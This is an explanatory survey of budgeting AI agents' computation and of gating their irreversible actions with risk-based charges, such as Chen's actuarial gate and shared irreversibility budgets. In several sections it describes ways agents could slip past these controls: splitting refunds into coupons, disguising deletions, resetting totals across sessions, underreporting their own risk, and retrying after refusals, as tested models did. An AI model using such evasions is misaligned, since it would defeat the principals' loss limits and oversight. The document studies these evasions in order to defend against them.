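Choosing which computation to run, and how long to spend choosing, also takes computation. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) model the problem as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. One more action stops computing and carries out whatever looks best. Solving this process exactly usually takes far more computation than it saves, so practical systems use approximations.

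The most common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. This works when every computation helps less than the one before, but the agent stops computing too early when it needs two results to change its decision. In Callaway and colleagues' main example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, with time for only a limited number of weather simulations. Evacuating a city counts as a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits hard counts as a loss of 20, so the manager should evacuate a city if its chance of severe damage is above 5%.

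The manager starts by estimating a 10% chance of severe damage for each city. In the manager's model, one simulation without severe damage lowers the estimate to 5%. Evacuating and staying are then equally good, so a manager who looks only one simulation ahead sees no value in running it. Two such simulations lower the estimate to 3.3%, which makes staying the better choice and saves the cost of the evacuation. Running the pair is worth nearly 0.3 units on average.

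The shop's change with a 15% failure probability has the same structure. One check can't alter the decision, but suppose a second $5 check catches 90% of the failures that the first one misses. The chance of an uncaught failure is then 0.15%, and the average gain is $425 − $60 − $10 = $355. The second check has to detect faults that the first one misses, though, and repeating the same trial run would probably miss the same ones.

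Another shortcut, the blinkered approximation, evaluates sequences of computations, but only sequences that concern a single option. It is more accurate but slower, and it doesn't apply directly to planning, where one computation can affect the value of many plans.

Callaway and colleagues instead estimate the value of a computation from two figures that are easier to calculate. The gain from thinking should be at least the gain from stopping after one computation, and at most the gain from having perfect information. For the shop's 2% change, perfect information is worth $490, so no check can be worth more than that. Their method takes a weighted average of such figures, subtracts a weighted penalty for the computation used, and finds the best weights through trial runs beforehand. On a task of choosing among several options, it scored 0.654. The best possible policy scored 0.660, the policy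 that looks one computation ahead scored 0.60, and thinking as long as possible scored 0.20.

They also counted the time spent choosing which simulation to run. In the tornado problem, the manager had 24 hours and 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The method led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly across the cities, even when they assumed that choosing took much longer. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that the extra layer is worth having only when the computations take much longer than choosing among them.

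In practice the regress ends because someone works out the rule in advance. The shop can tell its agent to run the check whenever the failure probability is between 0.014% and 11%, and applying that rule takes almost no computation. If the shop checks every change by default, skipping one check saves $5 at most, so it should never pay $6 for an analysis of whether to skip it. Forecasts add to the cost of the analysis and can be expensive. Token use rose sixfold in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

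### Allocators for language models and robots

Recent systems apply the same idea to test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses when it answers a question or chooses an action. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, decide how many times a language model should answer each question before taking a majority vote. The choices are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses. For each question, the allocator picks the number that maximises

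accuracy − λ × number of responses

where λ is the price of one response. Raising the price never increases total use, so a simple search finds the price that meets any average budget. In one of their tests on competition mathematics, an average of about two responses per question corresponded to a price of 0.021. On a group of questions that respond well to voting, accuracy rises from about 35% with one response to about 90% with sixteen. The 15 extra responses cost 0.315 at that price and gain 0.55, so sixteen responses are better than one. Questions that the model nearly always gets right get one response, and so do those it nearly always gets wrong, because more votes would rarely change whether the answer is right.

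Calculating the accuracies requires many responses to every question, so Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best number from easily computed features such as the question's length. They tested three models on 200 questions. For all three, the classifier's choices averaged 1.4 to 1.5 responses and gave higher accuracy than a random allocation that averaged 3. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was 55.0% accurate with an average of 1.45 responses and 53.4% accurate with 2.98. The method also gained 3.8 to 5.0 points over giving every question two responses, but that is a weaker comparison, because a vote between two responses can't produce a majority unless they agree, and two responses did no better than one.

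De Sabbata and colleagues train language models to balance accuracy against computation. They reward a chain of reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and penalise it for every token. They compared two Llama models trained this way with the same models trained only to reach correct answers. The smaller model used 23% fewer tokens and the larger one 32% fewer, averaging 146 per question instead of 215. Both were slightly more accurate.

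In a long task, an agent must also decide when to stop and plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) say in *Learning When to Plan* that an agent should make a new plan only if the expected improvement over its current plan outweighs the tokens used, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing course too often. Because of this instability, more thinking can make the result worse, which isn't supposed to happen with an anytime algorithm. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and on searching a network it could only partly see. It did best when it planned every few steps. In the search task, it backtracked most when it planned before every step.

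Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first on examples with plans at varying intervals and then by rewarding progress in Crafter minus a penalty for planning tokens. The trained model scored 0.387, against 0.379 for the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, and generated 85% fewer tokens. That figure overstates the savings from well-timed planning, because the smaller model had also practised the game. But the planning agent also did clearly better than an 8-billion-parameter model that had the same two stages of training without plans, which is a better test of the method. Without the first stage, however, learning to plan made the agent worse than one that never planned.

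*DLWM* (Huang and Shan, 2026) divides computation among competing interpretations of an ambiguous image. Its controller starts with four interpretations and a budget of 10 units. Developing an interpretation further uses 1 unit, merging two uses 0.5, and dropping one uses 0.1. The controller can answer at any point. Huang and Shan report 24% lower memory use and accuracy 2 to 5 points higher than existing methods.

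### When "risk" means difficulty

*AnyStep-WAM* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) appears to come closest to a risk-based compute budget, because its allocator sets the amount of computation based on a predicted risk. The system controls robots with world-action models, which predict future video and generate movements by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. More steps usually give more precise movements.

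The allocator runs one step as a preview. A small network uses that preview to predict a risk score and, for each possible number of steps, how closely the result would match the original model's. A higher risk score raises the required match, and the allocator picks the smallest number of steps that meets the requirement. It reuses the preview as the first step, so the prediction adds only about 3 milliseconds. The results below come from 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

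| Model | Steps, original | Steps, adaptive | Task success, original | Task success, adaptive | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 10 | 3.98 | 87.84% | 87.96% | 1.93 → 0.86 |
| FastWAM | 10 | 5.03 | 91.83% | 91.59% | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| LingBotVA | 25 for video, 50 for actions | 3.68 | 92.24% | 92.22% | 9.73 → 3.25 |

The number of steps fell by 60%, 50% and 85% (counting only LingBotVA's video steps), with almost no change in success. Much of the saving comes from retraining the models to work in fewer steps. The retrained Motus succeeded in 86.21% of trials with a fixed two steps, so adapting the number of steps raised success by only 1.75 percentage points and used about two more steps on average.

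The risk score measures how sharply the original model's predictions change direction as it removes the noise. Wang and colleagues state that it represents relative difficulty, not the probability of task failure. It tends to be higher when the robot is touching or gripping something, which may be when mistakes matter most. But it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. A robot setting down a full cup would get about the same score whether the table was bare or had a laptop on it, if the movement was equally hard.

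The language-model allocators have the same limitation. Zhai and colleagues count every wrong answer equally, as do De Sabbata and colleagues. The planning rule could account for harm if the reward subtracted losses, but the experiments rewarded progress in a game. For example, suppose the shop's agent can spend $5 checking either a product description or a database change, and the check catches 90% of errors in both.

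| Job | Chance of error | Accuracy gained | Cost of an error | Average loss avoided | Net value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | 40% | 36 points | $5 | $1.80 | −$3.20 |
| Database change | 1% | 0.9 points | $40,000 | $360 | $355 |

The shop should check the database change, but an allocator that maximises accuracy would check the product description, because that check raises accuracy forty times as much. Of the experiments described here, only the tornado simulation compares the harm a mistake would do with what it takes to avoid it.

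The allocator could maximise expected money instead of accuracy with little change to the mathematics, because Zhai and colleagues' proof that a higher price never increases total use doesn't depend on the score being accuracy. Getting enough data would be harder. Zhai and colleagues estimated accuracies from 48 responses to each question, which is enough to tell a 35% success rate from a 90% one. But if a type of database change fails once in a thousand times, 48 trials have only about a 5% chance of including a failure. The shop would have to get the probability from its world model, whose estimates contain errors, or from a much longer log.

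### Whether agents can forecast what they will spend

An allocator also needs to know what resources a task will use before it can weigh them against the benefit. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can estimate this. It distinguishes an internal budget of tokens from an external budget of resources that the agent's actions use up, such as money, time and storage space. The external budget differs from an action budget, which covers possible losses rather than the resources ordinarily used in doing the work.

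One study recorded five models working without a budget limit on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), questions that require web-style searches (Search-R1), software repairs (SWE-bench) and a simulated warehouse business. It then replayed each run, one turn at a time, to the model that produced it. At every turn except the last, the model had to either give a range for the resources it still needed or declare that it couldn't finish within the budget.

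| Model | Range correct, software repairs | Range correct, warehouse | False alarms | Tokens saved on failed runs by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 17.3% | 3.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 50.2% | 2.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 24.7% | 6.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 17.3% | 4.9% | 38.8% |

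The first two columns of figures show how often the true amount fell within the model's predicted range when the task could succeed. The best result in any of the four environments was about half. In every environment, all five models underestimated the amount still needed more often than they overestimated it. A model that was better at a task wasn't necessarily better at predicting how much it would need. For example, Opus answered the most search questions correctly, but Sonnet's ranges were right more often.

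For the warehouse, Lin, Wang and colleagues compared the models with a formula that assumes each resource will continue to be used at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted the use of storage space better than the formula did, especially early on, but the formula was often about as good at predicting how much money would be spent. The formula takes almost no computation, so comparing an agent's own forecast with it is a sensible first test of whether the forecast is worth the extra computation.

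Newer models may err in the other direction on some measures, as they did when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them to predict running times. So an operator can't apply the same correction to every agent and has to compare its own agent's forecasts with what the agent actually used.

The models in BAGEN were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still said the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run when the model first declared the task impossible still saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

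Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose each run uses $1 of tokens, 40% of runs fail, and early stopping saves half the tokens in failed runs but lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points. Early stopping then saves 20 cents per run and loses 3% of the value of a success, so it pays only if a success is worth less than about $7. The shop's database change is worth $500, so the agent should continue despite the warning, unless continuing increases the risk of damage.

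Training helped the models more with yes-or-no forecasts than with amounts. On the box-pushing puzzles, a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples. The ranges it predicted for the amount it would need contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after training on examples and then with rewards. Wider ranges contained the true value more than 90% of the time but were too vague for setting a budget, with midpoints typically off by 170%. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

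A forecast that is too low can itself create risk. An agent that runs out of tokens in these tests only leaves a puzzle or repair unfinished, but the shop's agent could run out halfway through moving the customer records. The allocator should therefore reserve enough computation, and enough of the risk allowance, to finish the move or undo it.

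## Charging one agent's actions against a budget

After the $5 check, the shop's agent knows more about its database change, but the change still has to be approved or blocked. One way to decide is to charge each action to a budget before it runs. Chen (2026) develops the mathematics for this in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*. In *Insuring Every Action*, from the same month, Chen implements it as software called the Actuarial Action Interface and tests it on simulations, recorded runs and a small live trial.

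### The charge and the safe default

Chen charges only for actions that change something outside the agent and that the agent can't freely and instantly reverse, such as payments, database writes and emails. Reasoning is free, since it draws on the compute budget instead. The charge, which Chen calls a toll, is

charge = risk of the action − risk of its safe default

or zero if the difference is negative. "Risk" here means a measure such as expected shortfall, applied to the forecast loss. Both forecasts assume that the agent behaves the same way afterwards, so the difference comes from this one action. The forecasts can come from a sandbox, a world model or an estimate based on past logs.

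Subtracting the default's risk matters when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the shop's customer table has a fault with a 1% chance of causing a $40,000 loss if left alone. The 95% expected shortfall of leaving it is $8,000. A repair with an expected shortfall of $16,000 is charged $8,000, and a repair with an expected shortfall of $1,600 is charged nothing, because it is safer than waiting. The safer repair doesn't earn a credit, so an agent can't increase its budget for a risky action by taking safe ones.

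Chen's safe default is the least committing action that still serves the same intent, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract between the agent's operator and whoever covers the losses has to specify the default before anyone knows the charge. Otherwise the operator could pick a default almost as dangerous as the action, leaving almost no difference in risk between the two.

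### A day with a $2,000 budget

Suppose the shop uses 95% expected shortfall as its risk measure and gives the agent $2,000 a day. The agent wants to make its database change, pay a $300 refund and email all its customers. The email has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that would cost $3,500 to fix, so its expected shortfall is $700. The safe defaults cause no loss in this example, and the forecasts are exact.

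| Proposed action | Charge | Budget before | Decision | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database change, unchecked | $16,000 | $2,000 | Refuse | $2,000 |
| Database change, checked | $1,600 | $2,000 | Run | $400 |
| $300 refund | $300 | $400 | Run | $100 |
| Mass email | $700 | $100 | Save as a draft | $100 |

The unchecked change would need eight days' budget. Spending $5 on computation cuts its charge by $14,400, so the budget can cover both the change and the refund. An agent can therefore spend on computation to make an action affordable, provided that the computation really lowers the risk.

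Chen's gate processes actions as they arrive and doesn't compare their value, so the result depends on the order. If the email came first, $1,300 of the budget would remain, and the gate would block the checked change, which is worth $405 on average. The shop could reserve part of the budget for valuable work, or require each action to earn at least the budget's shadow price.

As with any budget charged by expected shortfall, actual losses can exceed the limit. On one day in 500, the change fails despite the check, and the shop loses $40,300.

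### The budget theorem

Real forecasts aren't exact, so the gate uses an upper bound on each charge. If the bound fits within the remaining budget, the gate runs the action and deducts the bound. If it doesn't fit, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a human.

Chen proves that this keeps the agent within its budget, under one assumption: with probability at least 1 − δ, all the upper bounds hold together. Then, with at least that probability,

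sum of true charges ≤ sum of upper bounds ≤ starting budget

The gate never deducts more than what remains in the budget, so the total deducted can't exceed the starting budget. If all the bounds hold, each true charge is at most the amount deducted for it, so the total of the true charges can't exceed the starting budget either.

It is hard to guarantee that all the bounds hold together. If an agent takes 100 actions and each bound is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them hold is only 37% when errors are independent. For Boole's inequality to guarantee at least a 95% chance that all 100 hold, each bound must fail at most 0.05% of the time. An agent that adapts to the charges makes this harder, because it may drift towards actions whose bounds are too low. Chen notes that this feedback breaks the usual methods of calibrating bounds from past data.

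The theorem limits charges but does not show whether the agent does better work. Chen rejects the stronger claim that charging must improve the distribution of losses. The agent may have no safer way to do a job and stop, or the charge may lead it to choose a plan that is worse overall.

Chen's *Insuring Every Action* offers a guarantee that total losses stay within the total deducted, which is closer to what most principals would want. Each deduction, or reserve, must cover the action's actual loss with high probability, so reserves can be large. The shop's checked change fails in 0.2% of cases, more than the 0.05% allowed above, so its reserve would have to be the full $40,000, or 25 times its expected shortfall.

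### Measuring risk consistently over time

The shop example uses expected shortfall, but Chen uses a different reference measure because expected shortfall can make an agent contradict itself. A measure is time consistent if a plan that looks at least as safe as another in every situation that could arise tomorrow also looks at least as safe today.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example of expected shortfall breaking this condition. An agent judges plans by their average result in the worst 10% of cases. It has a 90% chance of winning 2 points and a 10% chance of reaching a fork. At the fork, it can take 0 points for certain or gamble on a 90% chance of winning 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 2.

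When the agent measures risk at the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those in which it reaches the fork. The gamble averages 0.7 points there and the certain option gives 0, so the agent plans to gamble. When it reaches the fork and measures again, the worst 10% of the remaining cases are those in which the gamble loses. The gamble now scores −2 and the certain option still scores 0, so the agent drops its plan.

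Under a budget, a gate could therefore approve the first half of moving the customer records and then refuse the second, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

One remedy is to keep judging everything from the starting point. At the fork, the agent would average over all the remaining outcomes, because reaching the fork already put it in the worst 10%. Another remedy is to nest the measure, so that each step applies expected shortfall to the next step's expected shortfall. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) contrasts this nesting with the "naïve" method of reapplying a one-off measure at every stage.

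Nesting is consistent but can be extremely cautious. Suppose a database change has a 4% chance of triggering a clean-up, and the clean-up has a 4% chance of losing $40,000. The chance of the loss is 0.16%, so the 95% expected shortfall measured from the start is $1,280. With nesting, the clean-up's expected shortfall is calculated first, at $32,000. The database change is then treated as a 4% chance of losing $32,000, which has an expected shortfall of $25,600. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent using nesting accepts a certain loss of 4 points to avoid a remote chance of losing 5.

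Chen uses the entropic risk measure:

risk = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γ × loss)]

The exponential gives large losses extra weight, and γ sets how much. If γ is 1/10,000 per dollar, the charge is $7,285 for the unchecked database change and $1,018 for the checked one. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), under a mild technical condition, the entropic measure with a constant γ is the only convex measure that is time consistent and depends only on the probabilities of the final losses. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) attributes the theorem to Kupper and Schachermayer. Nested expected shortfall doesn't contradict the theorem, because it also depends on when information arrives. In the clean-up example, the nested figure for the same 0.16% chance of losing $40,000 is $25,600 with an intermediate stage and $1,280 without one.

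The entropic measure has two drawbacks. Its charge can rise much faster than the possible loss. If the unchecked change could lose $80,000 instead of $40,000, its expected shortfall would double, but its entropic charge would be 5.6 times as large, at $41,043. A shopkeeper can also understand "the average of the worst 5% of cases" more easily than a value of γ. Expected shortfall is adequate for the three actions in the shop's day, since the shop measures each one once and the agent makes no further choices before the outcome. Moving the customer records takes several decisions, so it needs one of the consistent methods.

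### Why splitting an action doesn't pay

If small payments carry little or no charge, an agent can get around the budget by splitting a large payment into small ones. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen tested one $500 refund against ten $50 coupons, under a budget of 500. The refund needed a reserve of 675, so the gate refused it. Each coupon was below the limit for free payments, so all ten went through at no charge and the business paid out the full $500.

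The remedy is to charge for cumulative exposure. The system keeps a running total *E* of what the agent has already paid out and uses a function Φ(*E*) to price that total. An action costs the amount by which it raises Φ. Chen's test used

Φ(*E*) = 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50

The first coupon is free and each of the other nine costs 75, for a total of 675, the same as the single refund. This works for any Φ, because the intermediate terms cancel when the charges are added up:

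[Φ(*E*₁) − Φ(*E*₀)] + [Φ(*E*₂) − Φ(*E*₁)] + … + [Φ(*E*ₙ) − Φ(*E*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*E*ₙ) − Φ(*E*₀)

The charge depends only on the first and last totals, so splitting an action into pieces doesn't change it. But the agent could still gain by splitting. With a budget of 500, it could issue seven coupons worth $350 before the budget ran out, while the single refund would release no money. Chen therefore adds a rule that calculates the charge for a whole bundle before any part of it runs, which works only if the system recognises the coupons as a bundle.

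The cancellation works only if all the pieces go into the same running total. Chen calls the scope of a total an underwriting boundary, which might be one company's refunds in one currency over a rolling week. If an agent opens a new session, relabels a refund or works through a related company, its total may restart from zero.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, illustrates this with $1,000 of refunds split evenly across ten boundaries. Each boundary charges nothing for the first $100 and 50% after that, so the ten $100 refunds cost nothing. The proposed contract adds up everything under common control and charges 50% from the first dollar, for a total of $500. Pooling alone accounts for $450 of that, which is what the old formula would charge on a single $1,000 total. Someone still has to determine which accounts and sessions are under common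 control, which is harder when many agents share a budget.

The theorem also assumes that, inside a boundary, the risk depends on past actions only through the running total. This is reasonable for refunds, but it fails for combinations of actions that together create a risk, such as those that put an internal file behind a public link.

### Seven classes of action

The Actuarial Action Interface sorts every action into one of seven classes so that it can compare, for example, a database deletion with a refund. Each class has its own safe default.

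| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Add a row or save a note | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon within the cap | The action itself |
| Reversible edit | Update a row | Record the changes without applying them |
| Destructive change | Delete a table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Refund more than the cap | Draft it for human approval |
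| External commitment | Email a customer or file a report | Pass it to a human |

Actions in the first three classes use none of the budget, because subtracting an action's risk from itself leaves no extra risk. Reads are recorded in a separate budget, but Chen leaves the question of how much to charge for privacy to later work. Charging nothing for additive writes may be too lenient for some businesses. For example, a false order adds only one row to a database, but the warehouse may ship the goods.

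An action that fits several classes goes into the one that is hardest to undo, so a payment that also commits a supplier counts as an external commitment. The cap on small payments does not rise with the budget, because otherwise an agent with a large budget could make large refunds without having them charged against its budget. The defaults can vary between contracts. In the table, a mass email is referred to a human, while in the shop's example it is saved as a draft, as in Chen's mathematical paper.

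The software classifies an action by its effect, not by the name of the tool. When Chen disguised the permanent deletion of an account as "archiving", the reserve stayed at 1,000 and the gate blocked the action. However, one version of the system treated a deletion command hidden inside a general-purpose database tool as an ordinary external message, with a reserve of 230, and ran it. Chen then made the system read the command before setting its reserve, but this fix covers only the command patterns in the test.

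Each action passes through three stages. In the quote stage, the software identifies the action and its default and estimates the reserve, with a margin for error. In the bind stage, it sets the reserve aside and issues a token that permits only this action. In the commit stage, a separate program that holds the necessary passwords checks the token and carries out the action. If the relevant records have changed since the quote, the token is no longer valid, and the software must quote again or use the default. The language model never holds the passwords, so a planted instruction can make it propose a deletion but not carry one out, unless an attacker bypasses the interface.

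### What the gate released in tests

Chen measured the smallest budget, in reserve units, at which the gate let agents use half of their authority. Authority here is a weighted share of the actions the agents proposed.

| Environment | What Chen ran | Budget for 50% | Budget for 75% | Budget for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated cases | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Online retail | 30 recorded runs | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
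| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Databases | 360 replayed runs | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

The database tasks needed 22 times the budget of the refund tasks. Chen's text in one place puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but 6,457 is more plausible because the gate had already released 55% at 8,000. The gap partly reflects the charges Chen chose, since deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400 and the refund tasks included nothing comparable. Still, it shows that an operator can't copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

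The refund simulation gives the best evidence that pricing can beat a fixed limit. It counted the cost of wrongly refusing customers as well as the cost of wrong payments. A fixed limit on each action released 75% of authority and lost $287 on average. The gate with a budget of 700 released 77% and lost $147. With a budget of 1,000, it released everything and lost $302, the same as with no gate. The simulation had only five cases, and all the losses were invented.

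The database results show a sharper limit. Up to a budget of 5,500, the gate allowed no charged action and there were no losses. At 6,250 the average loss was $227. At 6,500 the budget was large enough for a deletion, 53% of runs carried one out, and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without a gate. Once good and bad deletions both fit the budget, the gate allows either. It also reserved far more than the actual damage, which was typically about $1,350 for a destructive action. If a shop set its budget equal to the loss it could tolerate, the agent could do very little.

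The live trial used gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all well behind the best current models. Each worked on a real database. One task involved removing a table that only looked unused, and another involved deleting old rows. Chen ran 150 trials across several budgets. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 trials of its standard version. Because the harmful actions needed reserves of several thousand, this result is more a check that the software works than a test of the idea.

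The table shows how many further charged actions each model proposed after a refusal, averaged over five trials.

| Model | Removing the table | Deleting old rows |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The order reverses between the tasks, although the 95% intervals of the highest and lowest scores overlap in both columns. None of the models reliably stopped trying after a refusal. Each new proposal is another chance to find a version that the system charges too little for, so the rules about splitting and disguised commands matter more.

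With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five trials, and DeepSeek deleted it in two. The average loss was therefore $1,350 with a GPT model and $540 with DeepSeek, so a principal who changes models should reconsider the budget too.

### Who should set the price

At the end of the shop's day, $100 remains and the email costs $700. If the acting model estimated its own charges, an estimate of $90 would let the email through. Such an underestimate need not be deliberate. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models rate an action as safer when they believe they took it than when they see the same action without that attribution. The effect is strongest for actions the model has just generated, which are the ones a gate has to charge for.

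Banks measure the risk used to set their own limits, which gives them an incentive to underreport it. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported risk levels substantially more often in the following quarter. Underreporting was especially frequent when risk in the financial system was high. If agents learn to complete as many tasks as possible, they could face similar pressure to underreport risk when their budgets are nearly empty.

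Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system takes prices from written tool specifications and a separate pricing service, never from the model. The system also decides each action's type, so a compromised agent can't label a final transfer as refundable. If it doesn't recognise an action, it charges the highest price among the types the action might belong to. It errs on the high side because operators can see when a high price holds up work, but they don't notice that a price is too low until a loss occurs.

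Even when the acting model has no role in setting charges, a conflict of interest can remain because its operator may also want them low. Chen considers an operator who pays the charges in money and gains from a model that often produces invalid commands. An invalid command never reaches the gate, so a carelessly written contract would record it as a safe outcome with no charge. In Chen's tests, Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid commands in all six pilot runs and at a rate of about 36% in a larger set.

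Suppose a successful action is worth $1,350, a failed one costs the operator $500, and the average charge is $7,131, close to the average reserve in those tests. A reliable model then loses the operator $5,781 per action, and a model that always fails loses only $500. A fee of about $5,280 for each invalid command would remove the failing model's advantage. Charges this far above the value of the work would also give the operator good reason not to use the agent.

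An operator might also declare a reliable model and run a cheaper, riskier one. In Chen's example, the switch saves $200 in charges and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, so the penalty must be at least $200 ÷ 0.3, or $667, to deter it. If nobody can detect the switch, no penalty is large enough.

An outside underwriter could set the price instead. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a premium that falls during a session while the agent only reads data and rises when the agent makes an irreversible change. The system alerts someone only if the session's estimated risk is high and the current action is hard to reverse, so harmless reading doesn't trigger alarms. However, an agent might be able to exploit this pricing by adding harmless reads to lower its premium before a risky action.

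It would be sensible for the shop's owner to choose the budget and the risk measure, a separate world model to forecast the losses, and ordinary code to calculate the charge. The acting model often has information that the forecaster lacks, such as why it chose a particular table, so its warnings are useful. The code could let those warnings raise a charge but never lower it.

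## Sharing one action budget among many agents

If a company runs fifty agents, each with its own budget and gate, its total exposure can go far beyond what it can bear even if every gate works correctly. To prevent this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an irreversibility budget, a single running account of exposure that all of a principal's agents draw on.

### Why separate limits don't cap the total

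In their example, each of the fifty agents buys supplies for one product line. Each order is capped at $50,000, and another rule limits how often an agent can order. The company tolerates up to $250,000 of exposure per trading day. On most days the agents order at different times, and total exposure stays below that limit. Then a supplier's price alert gives all fifty a good reason to buy at once. If each places one order at its cap, the company has committed $2.5 million without any agent breaking its rules. Even if the company can recover three-quarters of that, the remaining $625,000 of exposure is two and a half times the limit.

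Separate limits for each agent cap the total if they add up to the overall budget, as with the steps of a plan. But an equal split would give each agent $5,000 a day, which covers an order of about $9,600 at the charges in this example. The typical order is $15,000, so an agent couldn't place one even on a day when the other 49 bought nothing. Limits high enough for ordinary work add up to more than the company can afford to lose, so it also needs a limit on the total.

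*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already used the name "irreversibility budget" in a proposal for military drones. Each tool call gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. In a hypothetical mission, each of eight drones may use up to 5 points, and the whole group may use up to 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the drones can't all use their full budgets. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) makes a similar proposal for agents that issue refunds or change customers' accounts, with a cap on each action and a rolling total. It also recommends monitoring the total across agents built on the same model, because one update from the vendor could change how all of them behave.

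Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million in 2012, partly because it lacked a working limit across all its trading. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. According to the US securities regulator's ruling, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), some trading groups had position limits, but no automatic control stopped orders when the firm as a whole exceeded a limit. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected it to a control that could stop orders. Staff relied on a monitoring tool that showed trades only after they had happened, fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits.

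A shared limit would address both losses caused by one defective program, as at Knight, and losses caused by many agents reacting to the same news. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes a 2010 rule that already required such a limit. Before orders reach the market, brokers must block any that would exceed a preset total for a customer or for the firm.

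### How the shared account works

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deduct each action's exposure, measured as its 95% value at risk, from the budget. In the purchasing example, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but less than 48% in the worst 5% of cases. A $15,000 order therefore uses 52% of its value, or $7,800, of the budget, although the average loss is only $3,750. A pricing service outside the agents sets the deduction, as in a well-designed budget for a single agent.

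The system keeps a ledger for each agent, one for each workflow (a job that several agents may share) and one for the whole organisation. When an agent proposes an order, the software that controls its access to the outside world takes these steps:

1. Get the charge from the pricing service.
2. In the agent's, the workflow's and the organisation's ledgers, add the charge to the exposure already reserved or committed.
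3. If the result exceeds the budget in any of the three, refuse the order.
4. Otherwise, reserve the charge in all three and let the order proceed.
5. Confirm the reservation when the order goes through, or cancel it and return the charge if the agent drops the order.

Suppose an agent proposes a $40,000 order, which has a charge of $20,800. The balances here are made up.

| Ledger | Budget | Already reserved or committed | With this order |
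|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $50,000 | $10,000 | $30,800 |
| Workflow | $120,000 | $70,000 | $90,800 |
| Organisation | $250,000 | $235,000 | $255,800 |

The agent and its workflow both have enough budget left for the order, but the organisation doesn't, so the software rejects it. A human can still approve the order as an exception, in which case it counts against a separate, audited allowance instead of the ordinary budget.

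The software has to check the balance and reserve budget for one request before it handles another. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with three sub-agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, which shared a budget of 60 units and each had to make a call that cost 23. One version of the code checked the balance before a call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three checks returned the full 60 units, so every call went ahead and the sub-agents spent 69. Another version reserved a cautious 31 units before each call and never overspent in 30 trials, but it let only one sub-agent run, because two reservations would have come to 62.

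Khan's test counted tiny token costs, and Khan wrote the faulty code to demonstrate the problem. But the same pattern appears in 11 entries of Khan's catalogue of budget overruns, which draws on public reports about agent software. The problem is harder to avoid when the agents run on several computers. If each computer keeps its own copy of the balance and reconciles it later, two of them can spend the same money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured 2.6 microseconds for a reservation and its confirmation on a single machine with the ledgers in memory. A real system would also have to save each change and coordinate between machines.

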